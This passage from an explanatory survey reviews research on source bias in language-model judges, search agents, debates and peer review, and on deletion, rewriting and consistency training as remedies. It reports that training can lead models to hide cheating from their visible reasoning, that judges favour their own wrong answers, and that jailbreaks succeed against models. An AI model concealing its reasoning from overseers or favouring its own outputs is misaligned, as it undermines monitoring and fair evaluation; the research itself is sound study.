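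Penalising only the final output may not avoid the problem. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes simple training environments in which penalising a model for mentioning a form of cheating in its output also removed the mention from its reasoning. So a company that trains a model not to mention an author's background in its explanations could also lose the evidence in the model's reasoning.

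Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake as Google. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that such incidents can mislead developers about their current models, and that later models could partly inherit the habit if their training starts from the affected reasoning.

### Should a model name the source?

People can challenge a reason that appears in a model's reasoning. A university that does not want applicants' surnames to count can find "adds diversity value" in Grok's reasoning and overrule the decision, but it would find no such phrase in most of GPT-4.1's responses. Self-calling similarly leaves a record that people can challenge.

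But naming the source can make a biased decision sound principled. DeepSeek Reasoner openly cited the One-China Principle, but its rating of the Taiwan statement still depended on the author's nationality. In the Singapore résumé study, asking for an explanation before the decision did not reliably reduce the gaps between groups. Disclosure helps an auditor find a possible bias but does not correct it.

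If the reasoning never mentions the source, the source may have no effect, may affect the answer directly, or may change which facts the model treats as important. A source swap can separate the first possibility from the other two, but only if the test is large enough. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of the pairs produce different decisions, a test with 200 pairs has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 9 points at the usual significance threshold. With 1,600 pairs, it has the same chance of detecting a difference of about 3 points. An audit of 200 pairs could therefore easily miss every bias in the table above.

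## How much bias remains when source labels are deleted from the input?

Once a developer deletes a source label, any remaining bias must come from the rest of the text. In some experiments almost no bias remains, but in others deletion may leave more bias than it removes.

### Debates between copies of one model

Deletion has worked best in multi-agent debate, where several language models answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran debates between five copies of the same model. Each copy saw its own previous answer, labelled "your most recent opinion", and one other copy's answer, labelled as another agent's opinion. These labels should not matter, because the copies are the same model and equally reliable.

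Conformity is how often a copy switches to the other copy's answer after a disagreement, and obstinacy is how often it keeps its own. The two rates can add up to less than 1 because the copy can also switch to a third answer. On medical questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, the open model Qwen2.5-32B had a conformity of 0.800 and an obstinacy of 0.192, a gap of 0.608.

A gap does not prove that the labels caused the switching, because a copy that was unsure of its answer may have found the other one more convincing. To separate the two causes, Choi and colleagues assume that an agent holds some amount of belief α in each possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total. Reading an answer adds to the belief in it. The agent's own previous answer adds w_own and the other agent's adds w_peer, so that

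conformity − obstinacy = [(α_peer − α_own) + (w_peer − w_own)] / total belief.

The α terms are the beliefs before reading, and the total is the belief afterwards. The first difference reflects what the agent already thought, and the second reflects the labels. Suppose an agent has a belief of 3 in its own answer and 2 in the other one, and reading adds 1 to the first and 4 to the second. The beliefs become 4 and 6, and the gap divided by the total of 10 is 0.2 in favour of the other answer. If reading had added 2.5 to each, the gap would have been 0.1 in favour of the agent's own answer, so the labels have reversed its preference.

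Choi and colleagues then removed the source labels and listed the two answers in random order as "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2". Qwen2.5-32B's conformity fell to 0.512 and its obstinacy rose to 0.488, leaving a gap of 0.024. Across every combination of five models and four benchmarks, the average size of the gap fell from 0.23 to 0.07.

Two gaps of 0.157 remained in favour of the agent's own answer. Mistral 7B's gap on school maths problems had halved, but Llama 3.1 8B's gap on the medical questions was about as large as before and had reversed direction. The theory predicts that gaps between identical agents should average about zero, so these two results do not fit it well.

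Source identity is unusually easy to hide in this setting because both answers come from the same model and share its vocabulary, style and habits. The prompt is also the agent's only record of what it said earlier, so once the labels are deleted and the order is random, the agent has almost no way to tell which answer was its own.

On the medical questions, removing the labels also made Qwen2.5-32B 64% less likely to give up a right answer for another agent's wrong one, and 15% less likely to replace a wrong answer with a right one. However, overall accuracy in the debates hardly changed. Choi and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, anonymity should not be expected to raise accuracy, because it gives the agents no new evidence.

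The paper also reports results for five copies of the same model playing a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician, a programmer and a general assistant. Anonymity still removed most of the gap, but more remained than with identical agents (0.083 compared with 0.027 for Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.055 compared with 0.024 for Qwen2.5-32B). The roles may have left traces in the answers or given the agents different beliefs. Because all five agents were the same model, the experiment does not show what would happen in a debate between models from different companies. Such a debate would be much harder to anonymise, since the best current models can usually tell which company's model wrote a text.

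A last test measured whether anonymity stops agents from deferring to an expert. With labels, agents adopted the doctor's answer in 52% of disagreements and the assistant's in 64%. Without labels, those rates fell by a third, to 35% and 43%. But the "doctor" was no better at the medical questions than the assistant, with both scoring about 80%, so the test cannot show what a debate loses through anonymity when one participant knows more.

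### Search agents and the websites they prefer

Web pages differ in far more than their labels. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied 12 models acting as search agents, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and treated the website as the source. Khan and colleagues had earlier attached outlet names to prepared texts, but these agents ran their own web searches. They handled 4,822 requests, of which 1,500 were for products, 786 for places to stay and 2,536 for academic papers. Each search returned up to ten results with a title, a short extract and a web address, and the agent chose which ones to show the user.

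A site's results may be chosen more often because they are better or appear higher on the page, so the researchers controlled for both. Another model, which saw no addresses or site names, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers then compared results from different sites that met exactly the same requirements. They also reran each list in every rotated order, so each result appeared once in every position.

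From these comparisons they calculated a preference score for each site. A score of +10 means the agent would choose the site's results 10 percentage points more often than equally suitable results from an average site. In all three areas, every model preferred some sites and avoided others, and the models largely agreed on which. For example, all 12 preferred Walmart and ten preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia. Among the most common sites, the median score was +15 for preferred sites and −18 for avoided ones.

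These preferences could outweigh the user's requirements. Song and colleagues looked at pairs of results in which one met every requirement the other met, plus one more. They counted the cases in which the agent chose only one of the two. The table shows how often it chose the worse result, as a median across models and areas.

| Site of the worse result | Site of the better result | Worse result chosen |
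|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

The striking contrast does not isolate the effect of the site's name. Shopping agents avoided sites such as YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest and Reddit. A video about a shirt can match every listed requirement without offering the shirt for sale, so an agent may have had a good reason to pass over it.

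### What remained when the sites were hidden

To isolate the effect of the labels, Song and colleagues showed 11 of the models the same lists of results in three versions. The first hid the web addresses and replaced site names in the text with "the website", the second restored only the addresses, and the third was the original. On average, preferred sites scored 5.8 points higher in the original than in the fully hidden version, and avoided sites scored 5.9 points lower. In nine of the 11 models, the address alone accounted for more than 80% of the increase in the gap between preferred and avoided sites.

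The addresses must have had a real effect, because most of the change occurred between two new runs, one with the addresses hidden and one with them shown. Part of the change from the original results could still be regression to the mean. The researchers used those results to classify sites as preferred or avoided, and scores that were extreme partly by chance tend to shrink in any new run.

A change of about 6 points is much smaller than the median scores of +15 and −18. If those medians are typical, around three fifths of the preference remained after the labels were deleted. This estimate is rough because the medians cover the most common sites, while the 6-point changes cover all preferred and avoided sites.

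An experiment by Song and colleagues allows a second estimate. They paired equally suitable results, one from a preferred site and one from an avoided site, and made each agent choose one. They masked the site names in the text and showed each pair with its true addresses and with the addresses swapped, in both orders. This is a source swap, so any effect must come from the address. In shopping, agents chose a result 19 to 65 percentage points more often, depending on the model, when it had a preferred site's address instead of an avoided one's. The increase was 9 to 21 points for academic papers and 3 to 24 points for places to stay, though the effect for places to stay was not statistically significant for three of the models.

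These effects are larger than 6 points partly because the agents had to pick exactly one result. In the full lists, they could choose both results in a pair or neither, and the researchers counted either case as a tie.

In a related shopping test, five of the models chose between such pairs with the true addresses. A model with no preference would choose each product 50% of the time. Swapping the addresses shows how much of the preferred site's excess over 50% comes from the address, and the rest must come from the product's own text.

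| Model | Chose the preferred site's product | Excess due to the address | Excess due to the rest of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 9.6 points | 9.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 21.9 points | 12.0 points |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 29.4 points | 8.2 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 32.4 points | 13.3 points |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.4% | 21.9 points | 24.5 points |

Based on these figures, deleting the address would leave between about a fifth and a half of the preference, assuming the two tests used similar pairs of products. This result and the rough estimate from the full lists suggest that a substantial part of the preference remains, though the amount varies with the model and the task.

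### Recognition or real differences?

The remaining bias has two possible explanations, which call for different responses. The first is that agents may still recognise the site. One masked eBay listing for a rug kept its item number, condition ("New with tags") and quantity available, which is a familiar eBay format. If agents recognise the format and apply the same prejudice, the masking has failed to hide the source.

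Alternatively, the results may differ in ways the list of requirements does not capture, such as a clearer description or a page that sells the product. An agent is right to prefer such results, so there is no need to hide their source. Song and colleagues found that sites whose results met more requirements on average also tended to have higher preference scores. The correlation for the 20 most common sites was 0.78 in shopping, 0.60 for places to stay and 0.68 for papers. That fits both explanations, since these sites may also have pages that are better in ways the study did not measure, or models may have learned to favor them.

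A researcher could separate the two by asking each agent to name the site behind every masked result. If the preference is much stronger where the agent guesses correctly, recognition is probably involved, although recognisable pages might also be better.

### Filling gaps with the site's reputation

Some of the address's effect comes from missing information. In one case, a user wanted a child's shirt for under $50 and neither result showed a price. The agent chose Walmart's over eBay's, citing "typical Walmart pricing" in its reasoning. When Song and colleagues added the same suitable price to both products, all five models chose the preferred site's product less often, by 2.8 to 28.3 points.

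They also tested two instructions. Telling the agent that the web address had "no relation whatsoever to the product's price" changed the results by at most 1.3 points in either direction. Telling it that the avoided retailer usually had low prices lowered the preferred site's share by 7.4 to 22.5 points. The second instruction works by adding an opposing belief, which may be false, and whoever writes it must already know which site the agent avoids.

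Models can learn to favour a source from training that never states that preference. Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose the better of two products using direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They labelled the products with invented site names, such as Kelto and Varnis. When the better product carried a given name in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose the product with that name 70% to 75% of the time when both products were equally suitable. They chose it 25% to 29% of the time when the figure in training was 20%, and about 50% of the time when the training pairs were evenly split.

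The same method reduced an existing preference. Before training, the models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress in 54% to 63% of pairs of equal products. After training in which Amazon had the better product half the time, they chose it in 50% to 52%. The training rewarded only choosing the better product, so a developer who leaves labels in such data can unintentionally create a source bias.

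### Models as peer reviewers

Academic reviewing is a closer parallel to judging essays. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. For each paper, they changed only the details of an invented author.

All nine models favoured authors from highly ranked universities. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite rated accepted papers higher under a highly ranked university in 25.2% of comparisons, lower in 7.4%, and the same in the rest. Gender had smaller effects, which varied in direction between models. Seniority mattered more. Papers often received a higher rating under a senior researcher's name than under an undergraduate's, and rarely a lower one. A list of 100 publications at top venues also raised ratings.

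Some of the preference did not show in the final ratings. Ministral 8B gave accepted papers the same whole-number rating in 94.2% of comparisons between universities. But when the researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model had assigned to it, papers rated higher with the highly ranked university in 68.6% of comparisons and lower in 26.6%. Some of those differences may be tiny, since the averages have two decimal places, but even a small difference can decide a borderline case. With QwQ-32B, 21.4% of rejected papers crossed the acceptance threshold when listed with a highly ranked university, compared with 17.5% when listed with a lower-ranked one.

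Deleting the author's details would remove these gaps completely, because the versions of each paper would then be identical. That follows from the design, so it is weak evidence of what deletion would do for real authors, whose papers also differ in topic, phrasing and resources.

*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included a blind condition. GPT-4o mini acted as editor and reviewer for ten papers from *PNAS*, a multidisciplinary journal, with 40 invented author names at two prestigious and two less prestigious universities. Across all conditions, the model recommended rejection in 6.7% of its reviews. Naming an author lowered that rate by 1.7 percentage points compared with the blind condition. A less prestigious university raised it by 0.5 points compared with a prestigious one, but this result was statistically fragile. The editor's quality scores were also about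 1% lower for papers from less prestigious universities, a small but more robust effect.

Most of the change in rejections therefore came from naming an author at all, which a comparison between universities would not have shown. Overall, quality scores differed by gender by 0.3% or less. However, women's disadvantage relative to men in the rejection rate was 1.6 points greater at the less prestigious universities.

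Deleting names was not enough to create the blind condition. GPT-4o mini could still identify who wrote six of the ten papers, probably because its training data had included earlier versions or press coverage. Howell and colleagues altered the titles and abstracts until it no longer could. Their experience shows that the text alone may reveal who wrote a paper, which complicates their argument that a journal can blind a model "mechanically and verifiably" because it receives only the text it is given. Both studies used models that are now old, and current ones are much better at recognising authors.

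Another early study shows how a poor measure can exaggerate the benefit of deletion. In *Revealing Hidden Bias in AI*, Beatty, Masanthia and colleagues (2024) had four models write interview reports from CVs with and without personal details. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's total bias score for the reports was 28% lower with anonymous CVs, but two other bias detectors found no decrease. Claude had marked some sentences as biased that only called a competent candidate "she". Removing gender from the CV removes such pronouns from the report, whether or not the assessment becomes fairer.

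### What happened when people judged blind

Human institutions have also tried hiding identity, with mixed results. *The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing* (Blank, 1991) reports a randomised experiment at the *American Economic Review*. Referees who did not know the author's identity were more critical, and acceptance rates were lower. The pattern did not differ significantly between women and men, and authors at the top-ranked and low-ranked universities were largely unaffected. GPT-4o mini's reviews also became harsher when no name was given.

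Blind review can also change outcomes for reasons unrelated to bias. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment led by Tim Pleskac of Indiana University, compared the two systems on 530 conference submissions. Reviewers who could see the authors' names favoured papers with more senior coauthors. Only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under both systems, but the researchers attribute part of that low overlap to ordinary disagreement between reviewers. If a single paper does worse under blind review, that is therefore weak evidence that reviewers had favoured it because of its author's name.

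Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, evaluated a French programme in which the public employment service randomly sent employers either anonymous or named résumés. Employers who received anonymous résumés became less likely to interview and hire minority candidates.

Behaghel and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that firms volunteered for the programme, and those that did may have already treated minority candidates relatively well. The second is that anonymity stopped employers from making allowances for disadvantages. An employer who knows that a candidate belongs to a minority might read a gap in employment as a sign of discrimination elsewhere, but has no reason to read it that way on an anonymous résumé.

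This is the problem in Kilbertus and colleagues' linear example, and a language model could run into it with anonymous applications. That depends on whether the model makes such allowances when it sees the name. The résumé and loan experiments with recent models suggest that some favour minority candidates.

### When is deleting the label enough?

Deleting source labels works best when the texts would look much the same whoever produced them. This is true of text from copies of one model and of Christian and Mazor's templated scenarios. An application form with fixed answers comes closer to this than a personal statement does. The Singapore résumés did not meet this condition even without names, because their languages and hobbies differed.

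The judge must also be unfamiliar with the text, which is more likely with a student's new essay than with a paper that has circulated as a preprint. And the source should not be needed to interpret the rest of the evidence, as it was for some of the French résumés.

A developer can check the first two conditions by asking the judge to name the source of each blind text and comparing its accuracy with chance. Accuracy above chance suggests that the text still contains clues to its source. Bias can persist even when accuracy is low, so the developer also needs to compare the blind ratings of texts that make the same argument but come from different sources. Deleting more labels will not close any gap between those ratings.

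## Does rewriting the style remove what the labels left behind?

Anonymity worked in debates between copies of one model because the copies write alike. When an LLM judge compares its own answer with another model's, the unlabelled answers may still differ in vocabulary, sentence length and punctuation, which could reveal which one is its own. Rewriting could remove those differences. Researchers have tested this mainly on self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs.

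### The self-recognition hypothesis

The idea that judges prefer their own texts partly because they recognise them comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles. In separate prompts, the researchers then asked each model which of two unlabelled summaries was better and which was its own. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, and after training on 500 examples GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both exceeded 90%. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them.

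Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. They also labeled the summaries with their sources and then swapped the labels. On one of their two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred whichever summary carried its own name. The swap made no clear difference on the other dataset, or for Llama 2 on either. A source swap tests only the effect of a stated source, while the hypothesis concerns one the model infers.

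### Two synonyms

A text has no single correct summary, so a judge that prefers its own may sometimes be right. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) avoided this problem by using 2,086 multiple-choice questions about long stories and magazine articles. Five models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3) each chose an option and gave a short reason. Each model then read the passage and two models' answers and judged which answer was correct. The researchers asked for each verdict twice, with the order of the answers reversed, and discarded inconsistent verdicts. They kept only pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong.

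They call self-preference harmful when a judge picks its own answer although the competitor's is objectively better. Only the three larger models showed a marked tendency to do this. DeepSeek-V3, for example, picked its own answer in 73% of its comparisons, but its answer was better in 66%. When the judge's own answer was wrong, recognising that answer as its own correlated with preferring it (correlation 0.63).

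A model from outside the group disguised each judge's answer by replacing two words with synonyms. The judges became worse at recognising their own answers and more accurate when those answers were wrong. Mahbub and Feng give exact figures for four additional judges.

| Judge | Correct verdicts when its own answer was wrong | Recognised its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
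| Kimi K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

The gains are small, and three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. Mistral Small gained the most, but reduced recognition is unlikely to explain its gain because it almost never recognised its own answers even before the edits. Lower answer quality is also an unlikely explanation. Human raters found no difference in quality between 500 originals and their edited versions, and the same edits had much less effect on judges comparing two other models' answers.

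Rewriting the style can also make a judge abandon a correct answer. When Mahbub and Feng included cases where the judge had been right, overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges but fell by 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3, one of the models with the most harmful self-preference.

A similar method worked on code, where style is easier to separate from content because a program can be rewritten and still produce the same output. After another model restyled the code, two Llama judges were at least as accurate as before against each of six competing models. Some of these comparisons used a few dozen cases or fewer.

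### A full paraphrase

Self-recognition and harmful self-preference both increased when Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase the competitor's answer. They expected this to help more than changing two words had, because it put both answers in the judge's own style.

Their explanation is that a judge can favour an answer because its style is familiar or because it matches the judge's own answer. Once the styles match, only the second reason remains, so the judge picks the answer that matches its own, which in the harmful cases is wrong.

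Mahbub and Feng tested this by pairing each model's answer with a reason written by the other model. Suppose the judge had chosen B, which is wrong, and the competitor had chosen C, which is right. The judge now sees B with a reason written by the competitor, and C with a reason it wrote itself. It should pick B if it is guided by its earlier belief, and C if it is guided by familiar writing. The three larger models moved towards C and the two smaller ones towards B. Mahbub and Feng conclude that the stronger models prefer their own writing even when it contradicts their earlier choice.

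However, the quality of the reasons could produce the same pattern. Larger models probably write more convincing arguments, so a large judge would find its own case for C persuasive, and a stronger competitor's case for B would sway a small judge. Mahbub and Feng did not control for persuasiveness, and they list this as a limitation.

Paraphrasing sometimes reduces the bias instead of increasing it. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 rewrote models' responses in other styles, such as a humorous one, and self-preference fell without disappearing. The study suggests that the content of the responses may account for the rest. One difference between the experiments is which model did the rewriting. A judge that paraphrases a competitor's answer gives it the judge's own style, and may also weaken an argument it disagrees with. A developer who wants to disguise answers therefore has good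 reason to have a model other than the judge rewrite them.

### How much of the bias is about the source?

All these estimates count a vote for the judge's own wrong answer as self-preference. But the judge has already failed the question, so it may be poor at judging anyone's answer to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the judge voted for that instead. For a question x, the self-preference is

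Δ(x) = s(x, own answer, competitor's answer) − s(x, other wrong answer, competitor's answer),

where s is the probability that the judge votes for the first of the two answers. If the judge is simply guessing, it will vote for both wrong answers about equally often and Δ will average zero.

The table shows the results for three of Mahbub and Feng's judges, on the same reading questions.

| Judge | Voted for its own wrong answer | Voted for another model's wrong answer | Difference, in points |
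|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 |

The two small models judged their own mistakes more harshly than other models'. This fits Mahbub and Feng's finding that small judges do not show harmful self-preference. Llama 4 Scout kept less than a fifth of its apparent bias. Roytburg and colleagues did not retest DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 4 Maverick as judges.

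They applied the control to four sets of earlier experiments, with 37,448 comparisons in all. It accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. The effect reversed on the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior summaries. The earlier figures for harmful self-preference are therefore much too high as measures of source-driven bias.

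Some of the bias remained after the rewriting, mostly in larger models. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23.3 points and Qwen2.5 72B by 19.3.

The control also helps test the shared-belief explanation. A judge that believes B is correct will vote for B whoever wrote it, so when the other model made the same mistake, belief affects both votes equally. Roytburg and colleagues ran a version limited to identical wrong answers on maths, coding and general knowledge tests. Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own answers by 13.5 points and Qwen2.5 32B by 11.8, while most of the other judges showed little or no preference for their own. For Llama and Qwen, the wording or the reasoning must have caused the extra votes. Rewriting might reduce that preference, but nobody has yet repeated the synonym and paraphrase tests with this control, so it is unclear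 how much of the remaining bias it would remove.

Newer judges can also favour their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether a program would pass specific tests, then ran the tests to check. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. That ratio overstates the problem, because GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly and so almost never passed other models' failing code. The ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8. When judges checked whether a response followed simple instructions such as "no commas", most showed no statistically significant self-preference.

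### Disguising a human author

Tools that hide a person's writing style aim to protect privacy, but a developer could also run an essay through one before a model judges it. *I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B. The model first reads five texts by an author and describes their sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. It then rewrites each new text to suppress those habits while keeping the meaning.

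The researchers trained one classifier to recognise ten bloggers and another to recognise nine people who write Google reviews. The rewriting cut the classifiers' F1 scores, where 100 is perfect, from 66 to 26 for the blogs and from 77 to 21 for the reviews. The result depends heavily on which model does the rewriting. With MiniCPM3 4B, the scores fell only to 49 and 48.

An ordinary paraphrase, made without a description of the author's style, achieved most of the reduction, with scores of 37 and 29. It also stayed closer to the original meaning, based on an automatic similarity score. Adding random noise to the text hid the bloggers far better, with a score of 7, but made the writing almost unreadable.

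These scores apply when the person trying to identify the author has seen only unaltered texts. When the researchers retrained the review classifier on rewritten reviews, it scored 35, well above the roughly 11 expected from guessing among nine people. Khan, He and colleagues think their classifiers relied partly on content that the rewriting left in place. Desai and colleagues report that rewriting human texts with AI is only a partial defence against current language models.

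Even a successful rewrite can change what the author meant. In one published example, a blogger mentions "an interesting article on human stupidity". The rewrite changes this to a piece about "human behavior patterns", which hides both the blogger's bluntness and their opinion.

### Removing the user's identity from a question

Rewriting can also remove a source that the user states outright. People often add facts about themselves to questions, as in "As a high school student, I wonder which European countries use the euro". Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, developed a method that removes such facts when they don't matter:

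1. A program finds the stated identities, and a language model decides whether removing each one would change the information needed to answer.
2. The model deletes the irrelevant ones and answers the rewritten question.
3. If the developer wants a personalised answer, the model adjusts only its presentation for the user. A check then compares the two versions, and the user receives the neutral one if the meaning has changed.

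Zhang and colleagues tested the first two steps with 18 identities, three open models and four sets of questions. They measured how far each identity's accuracy, or a similar score, was from the average over all identities. In the version published in July 2026, they report that the method reduced these disparities by 66.3% on average. In the January preprint, they reported 77.4%, using a different test of whether models refuse harmful requests.

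Most of the disparities were small to start with. On 790 questions about common misconceptions, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy for a typical identity differed from the average by 0.89 percentage points, or about seven questions. The method reduced this to 0.15 points, or about one question. Each result comes from a single run, so chance may account for some of the change. The largest improvement was for gpt-oss-20B on general-knowledge questions, where the typical difference fell from 4.5 points to 0.25.

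Telling the model not to use the person's identity was less reliable. It reduced the disparities on three of the four question sets but increased them on the fourth. Such instructions have also had mixed results elsewhere.

The main drawback is the extra processing before every answer. Accuracy barely changed, although on general-knowledge questions it was 49.1%, compared with 50.1% for questions that had never mentioned an identity. Two of the researchers checked 500 rewritten questions and approved 98.8% of them. The model's errors included removing "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair, and keeping "full-time worker" in a question about whether Americans are working longer hours.

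The method handles only identities that the user states, so a user who writes in a dialect or mentions going to a mosque could still receive a different answer. Zhang and colleagues leave writing style and expressed preferences to future work.

### When the content reveals the source

Suppose a hospital asks a model to judge how well staff comments support their conclusions, without favouring any profession. A night nurse writes the comment in the top row of the table, and an editor removes more clues to its source at each stage.

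| Stage | Text | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Speaking as a night nurse, I reckon 12-hour shifts are a killer: my ward had three drug errors last month, all in the last hour of a shift." | Nothing |
| Delete the label | "I reckon 12-hour shifts are a killer: my ward had three drug errors last month, all in the last hour of a shift." | The author's job, and with it a reason to trust the account |
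| Rewrite the style | "Twelve-hour shifts are dangerous: my ward had three medication errors last month, all in the last hour of a shift." | The informal voice, and the hint of doubt in "I reckon" |
| Remove personal details | "Twelve-hour shifts are dangerous: a hospital had three medication errors in one month." | First-hand knowledge, and the timing that linked the errors to long shifts |
| Remove the revealing opinion | "A hospital had three medication errors in one month." | The conclusion |

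Removing the label and the style does little damage to the argument, but each further deletion removes something the model needs to judge it. The timing of the errors suggests that the author works on the ward, but it is also the best evidence in the comment. The complaint about long shifts makes the author more likely to be a nurse than a manager, but it is also the claim the model has to assess. By the last row, the deletions have hidden the source well but have also removed the whole argument.

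Some current models can detect where ideas came from even after someone else has completely reworded them. Desai and colleagues tested models on stories that people had written in their own words from a language model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised that the ideas came from an AI in 98% of the stories. Other leading models did worse, and Gemini 4 Argon managed only 30%. The task required only a choice between human and AI, which is much easier than naming an author or a social group.

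Mahbub and Feng describe a similar limit for LLM judges. A judge could eliminate self-preference completely only if its verdicts didn't depend on its beliefs about what is correct, and then it couldn't assess answers at all. They suggest aiming instead for a judge that doesn't rely too heavily on what it already believes.

How much an editor can safely remove therefore depends on what the reader is judging. An editor can delete the line about volunteering at a mosque from an accountant's résumé, because a recruiter can still compare the candidate's qualifications without it. But a teacher can't mark an essay on religious freedom without seeing the student's position, even if that position makes the student's religion easy to guess.

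## Can training make a model indifferent to the source?

If removing the source from a text would damage the argument, a developer can try changing the model instead. Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way to a prompt with and without an irrelevant addition. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, express this goal as f(g(x)) = f(x), where x is a prompt, g(x) is the same prompt with the addition, and f is the model's answer. If the addition is a source label, f(x) is the blind answer, and the training aims to make the model give that answer even when the label is in the prompt.

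Much of the research on this method concerns sycophancy, where the source is the user and the addition is a hint about which answer the user prefers.

### One pair of prompts

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) gives an example. A maths question asks for the product of −8 and −4 and offers four options: (A) −4, (B) 4, (C) 32 and (D) −32. A second prompt is identical except that it opens with "I believe the best solution is B, any disagreements?" The simplest form of consistency training uses the pair as follows:

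1. The developer gives the model the question without the hint and records its answer, for example C.
2. The developer gives the model the same question with the hint.
3. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that C becomes a more likely answer to the version with the hint.
4. The developer repeats this with many questions and many wordings of the hint.

The training target is the answer the model gives when the source is hidden, so nobody has to know the correct answer. Song and colleagues instead used preference training on product choices, which requires knowing which product is better.

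Researchers have developed several versions, which differ in what they compare between the two prompts:

- Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) compares the model's outputs, as in the steps above.
- Activation consistency training (ACT) compares activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it reads. It looks at the words that both prompts share after the hint, and reduces the squared distance between their activations with the hint and those the original model had without it.
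- Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier word when it processes a new one.
- Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) compares how often the model gives the hinted answer with and without the hint.

RMCT uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Let p be the share of answers that match the hint when the hint is present, and p₀ the share without it. Each answer to the hinted prompt earns the reward

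r = −(p − p₀)(y − p),

where y is 1 if the answer matches the hint and 0 if it does not. Suppose the model answers B 60% of the time with the hint and 20% without it. Each B then earns −0.4 × 0.4 = −0.16, and every other answer earns −0.4 × −0.6 = +0.24, so B becomes less common. Once the two rates are equal, every answer earns 0.

### Early results, with wrong hints only

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) introduced ACT and compared it with BCT in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They first tested whether matching activations could work in principle. They replaced the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open Google model, as it read a question with a wrong hint, using activations from the same question without the hint. This raised the share of answers that avoided the user's suggestion from 49% to 86%. Training the model to produce such activations itself, as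 ACT does, raised the share to only 64%, and BCT raised it to 62%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger model, already avoided the user's wrong answer 86.0% of the time, so there was little left to correct. That rate rose to 86.7% with ACT and 89.2% with BCT. Its accuracy on the same questions without hints fell slightly, from 90.3% to 87.8% with ACT and 89.1% with BCT.

The effect was much larger on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request as something like role play. BCT reduced the success rate of one set of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT reduced it only to 52.2%. But the BCT model also answered fewer harmless requests that looked harmful, and on one test the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. Irpan and colleagues warn that models trained to ignore irrelevant information might learn to ignore too much.

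BCT records its target answers once, before training begins. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that models then tend to memorise the surface form of the training examples. In their version, the model being trained writes its own answer to the hinted prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees the prompt without the hint, calculates how likely it would have been to write each word of that answer. Training reduces the difference

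log P(word | prompt with hint) − log P(word | prompt without hint),

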